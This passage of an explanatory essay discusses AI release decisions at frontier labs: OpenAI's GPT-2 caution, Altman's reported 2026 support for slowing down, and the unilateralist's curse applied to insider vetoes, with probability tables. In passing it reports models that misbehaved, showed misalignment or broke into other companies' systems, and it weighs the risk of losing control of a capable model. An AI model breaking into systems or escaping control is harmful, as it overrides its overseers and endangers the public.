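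GPT-2 is weak evidence against later alarms. OpenAI was worried about misuse, not loss of control, and it expected the problems of large models to grow. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and might have to create them. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was partly practice, so the lack of harm does not show that it was a mistake.

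Even a long run of harmless models is limited evidence of safety. Suppose a company has released 20 models without a disaster, and each release carried the same independent risk p. The chance of that record is (1 − p)²⁰, which is still about 5 percent when p is 14 percent. The record alone therefore cannot firmly rule out a risk of one in seven per release, and it is even weaker evidence about a much more capable model.

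A reviewer's past false alarms should affect how much weight managers give the next warning. If a reviewer has predicted serious harm from ten models in a row and been wrong every time, managers can fairly ask what is different about the eleventh.

Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was starting to treat concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence it would "just keep shipping".

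### What the same leaders said in 2026

Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Altman believed OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. A month earlier he had told TIME, "I think it is a good time to slow down," citing research that showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*.

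Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that Altman expected companies to have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he thought the shift towards safety was worth the trade-off. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reported that when he proposed a cap on AI's intelligence on 30 November, he still wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

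None of this proves that the earlier dissenters were right about release dates. A leader can consistently believe that GPT-4o was safe enough to launch quickly and that the models of 2026 are not. Supporters of iterative deployment could even claim a success, because OpenAI watched its models, saw them misbehave and slowed down, though part of what it learned came from models that had broken into other companies.

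Altman's change of emphasis supports Leike's complaint more strongly. Research on controlling advanced models takes years, so a company that waits to see misalignment before investing heavily in that research starts late. The superalignment team's four-year plan would have run until July 2027. Nobody knows what the team would have discovered, but by 2026 OpenAI was slowing down partly because of the problem it had created the team to solve.

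### When one objection is enough

Even honest, well-informed dissenters make mistakes, and the more of them who have a veto, the more good releases the company blocks. Suppose ten insiders each have a veto, and each wrongly objects to 5 percent of good releases. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody objects to a good release is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the company blocks about 40 percent of good releases.

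*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models N people who want only the common good, any of whom can take a certain action alone. Each person estimates the action's true value, V, with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the chance that at least one person takes a harmful action is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

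If an action's true value is −1 and each person's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, one person deciding alone wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time, but at least one of five does so about 58 percent of the time. In effect, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If anyone can block the action instead, the most pessimistic person decides, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support.

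A company can weaken the curse by requiring more than one objection. The table assumes that each of ten insiders objects to a good release 5 percent of the time and to a dangerous one 50 percent of the time.

| Objections needed to block | Good releases blocked | Dangerous releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 99.9% |
| Two | 9% | 99% |
| Three | 1% | 95% |
| Six (a majority) | Almost none | 38% |

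In the table, requiring two objections to block a release looks much better than requiring one, while requiring a majority lets through most of the dangerous releases. But colleagues read the same test results and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent, and a second objection adds less information than the table implies.

The argument is only a limited defence of what leaders did. No frontier lab is known to give every insider a veto, and the signatories of the right-to-warn letter did not ask for one. Bard's reviewers wanted someone to forward their recommendation.

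### One overconfident lab among several

The same reasoning applies to releases. Suppose five labs can each build a certain dangerous model, and each wrongly judges it safe 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Labs also profit from releases, so they probably underestimate danger more often than they overestimate it, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assumed that errors in either direction were equally likely.

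One independent researcher nearly overturned OpenAI's plan to release GPT-2 in stages. CSET recounts that Connor Leahy reproduced the model and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, including sharing information and reasoning. People can also set a higher bar for acting when others could act too. In one version of the model, they should act only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, and 1 when four could. Or they can defer to a vote or a common rule, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. By this logic, a lab about to release something that its rivals have held back should ask what those rivals may have noticed, and a lone objector should ask why nine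 colleagues are not worried.

Objections inside labs can also offset the curse between labs. If all five labs required two objections to block a release, as in the table, and everyone's errors were independent, the chance that at least one lab released the dangerous model would be about 5 percent. If one of the five instead required a majority to object, the chance would rise to about 64 percent. A careful lab cannot protect the public by itself, but the example gives it no reason to become less careful.

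Bostrom and colleagues admit that unilateral action has often turned out well. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting strong pressure to conform. Staff at frontier labs face similar pressure, since objecting can put their jobs and sometimes their shares at risk, so they may well object too rarely.

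### Who may decide for the public

A dissenter can be correct about a model and still lack the authority to decide for everyone else. The public did not elect OpenAI's 2023 directors or the employees who sign open letters, and when they hold back a model, millions of people who might benefit from it go without.

Altman makes a similar argument about concentrated power. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contrasts a future in which a few hold power with one in which people in general do. At the trial, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, Altman said that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

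Nobody elected Altman either. The Decoder pointed out that his principles focus on giving everyone access to AI, which lets OpenAI remain a central provider. Customers can choose how to use a model, but they don't decide whether OpenAI trains the next one. If that model escaped control, people who never use it would also suffer.

OpenAI's directors in 2023 had the best legal claim to decide, because they had a duty to its mission. Executives have authority because a board gives it to them. Employees have neither that duty nor that authority. Their claim rests on what they know, which is a strong reason to hear them out but a weaker one to let them decide.

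A vote among lab staff would not settle the matter. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to people who can carry out a project may be skewed, since it excludes those who lack the ability only because they thought the project harmful and stayed away. Many people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build have never applied to a frontier lab, and some who joined one have since resigned.

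Until someone with a public mandate decides, companies should arguably prefer whichever choice is easier to reverse. A company can release a delayed system next month, but it may not be able to undo a loss of control. This argument supports short delays better than long ones, because delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Insiders who withheld a useful technology for years would be deciding for the public just as much as executives who released a dangerous one.

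Several people in these disputes would rather leave the decision to governments. Taylor and Summers agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

### How much depends on the danger

The case for gradual release and the record of harmless models are good reasons to launch a model whose failures people can see and repair, but poor reasons to launch one that might escape control. The arguments about money and influence also depend on how dangerous the model is, because any money or influence a company gained from a catastrophic release would come too late to be useful.

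The question of who may decide and the arithmetic of the veto apply however dangerous the models are, but the danger determines how many objections should be enough to block a release. In the example with ten insiders, requiring one objection instead of two blocks about 32 more of every 100 good releases and about one more of every 100 dangerous ones. If one release in 20 is dangerous, letting one person block a release is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than about 600 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one. Few ordinary product faults are that much worse than a delay of several weeks, but losing control of a very capable model could be.
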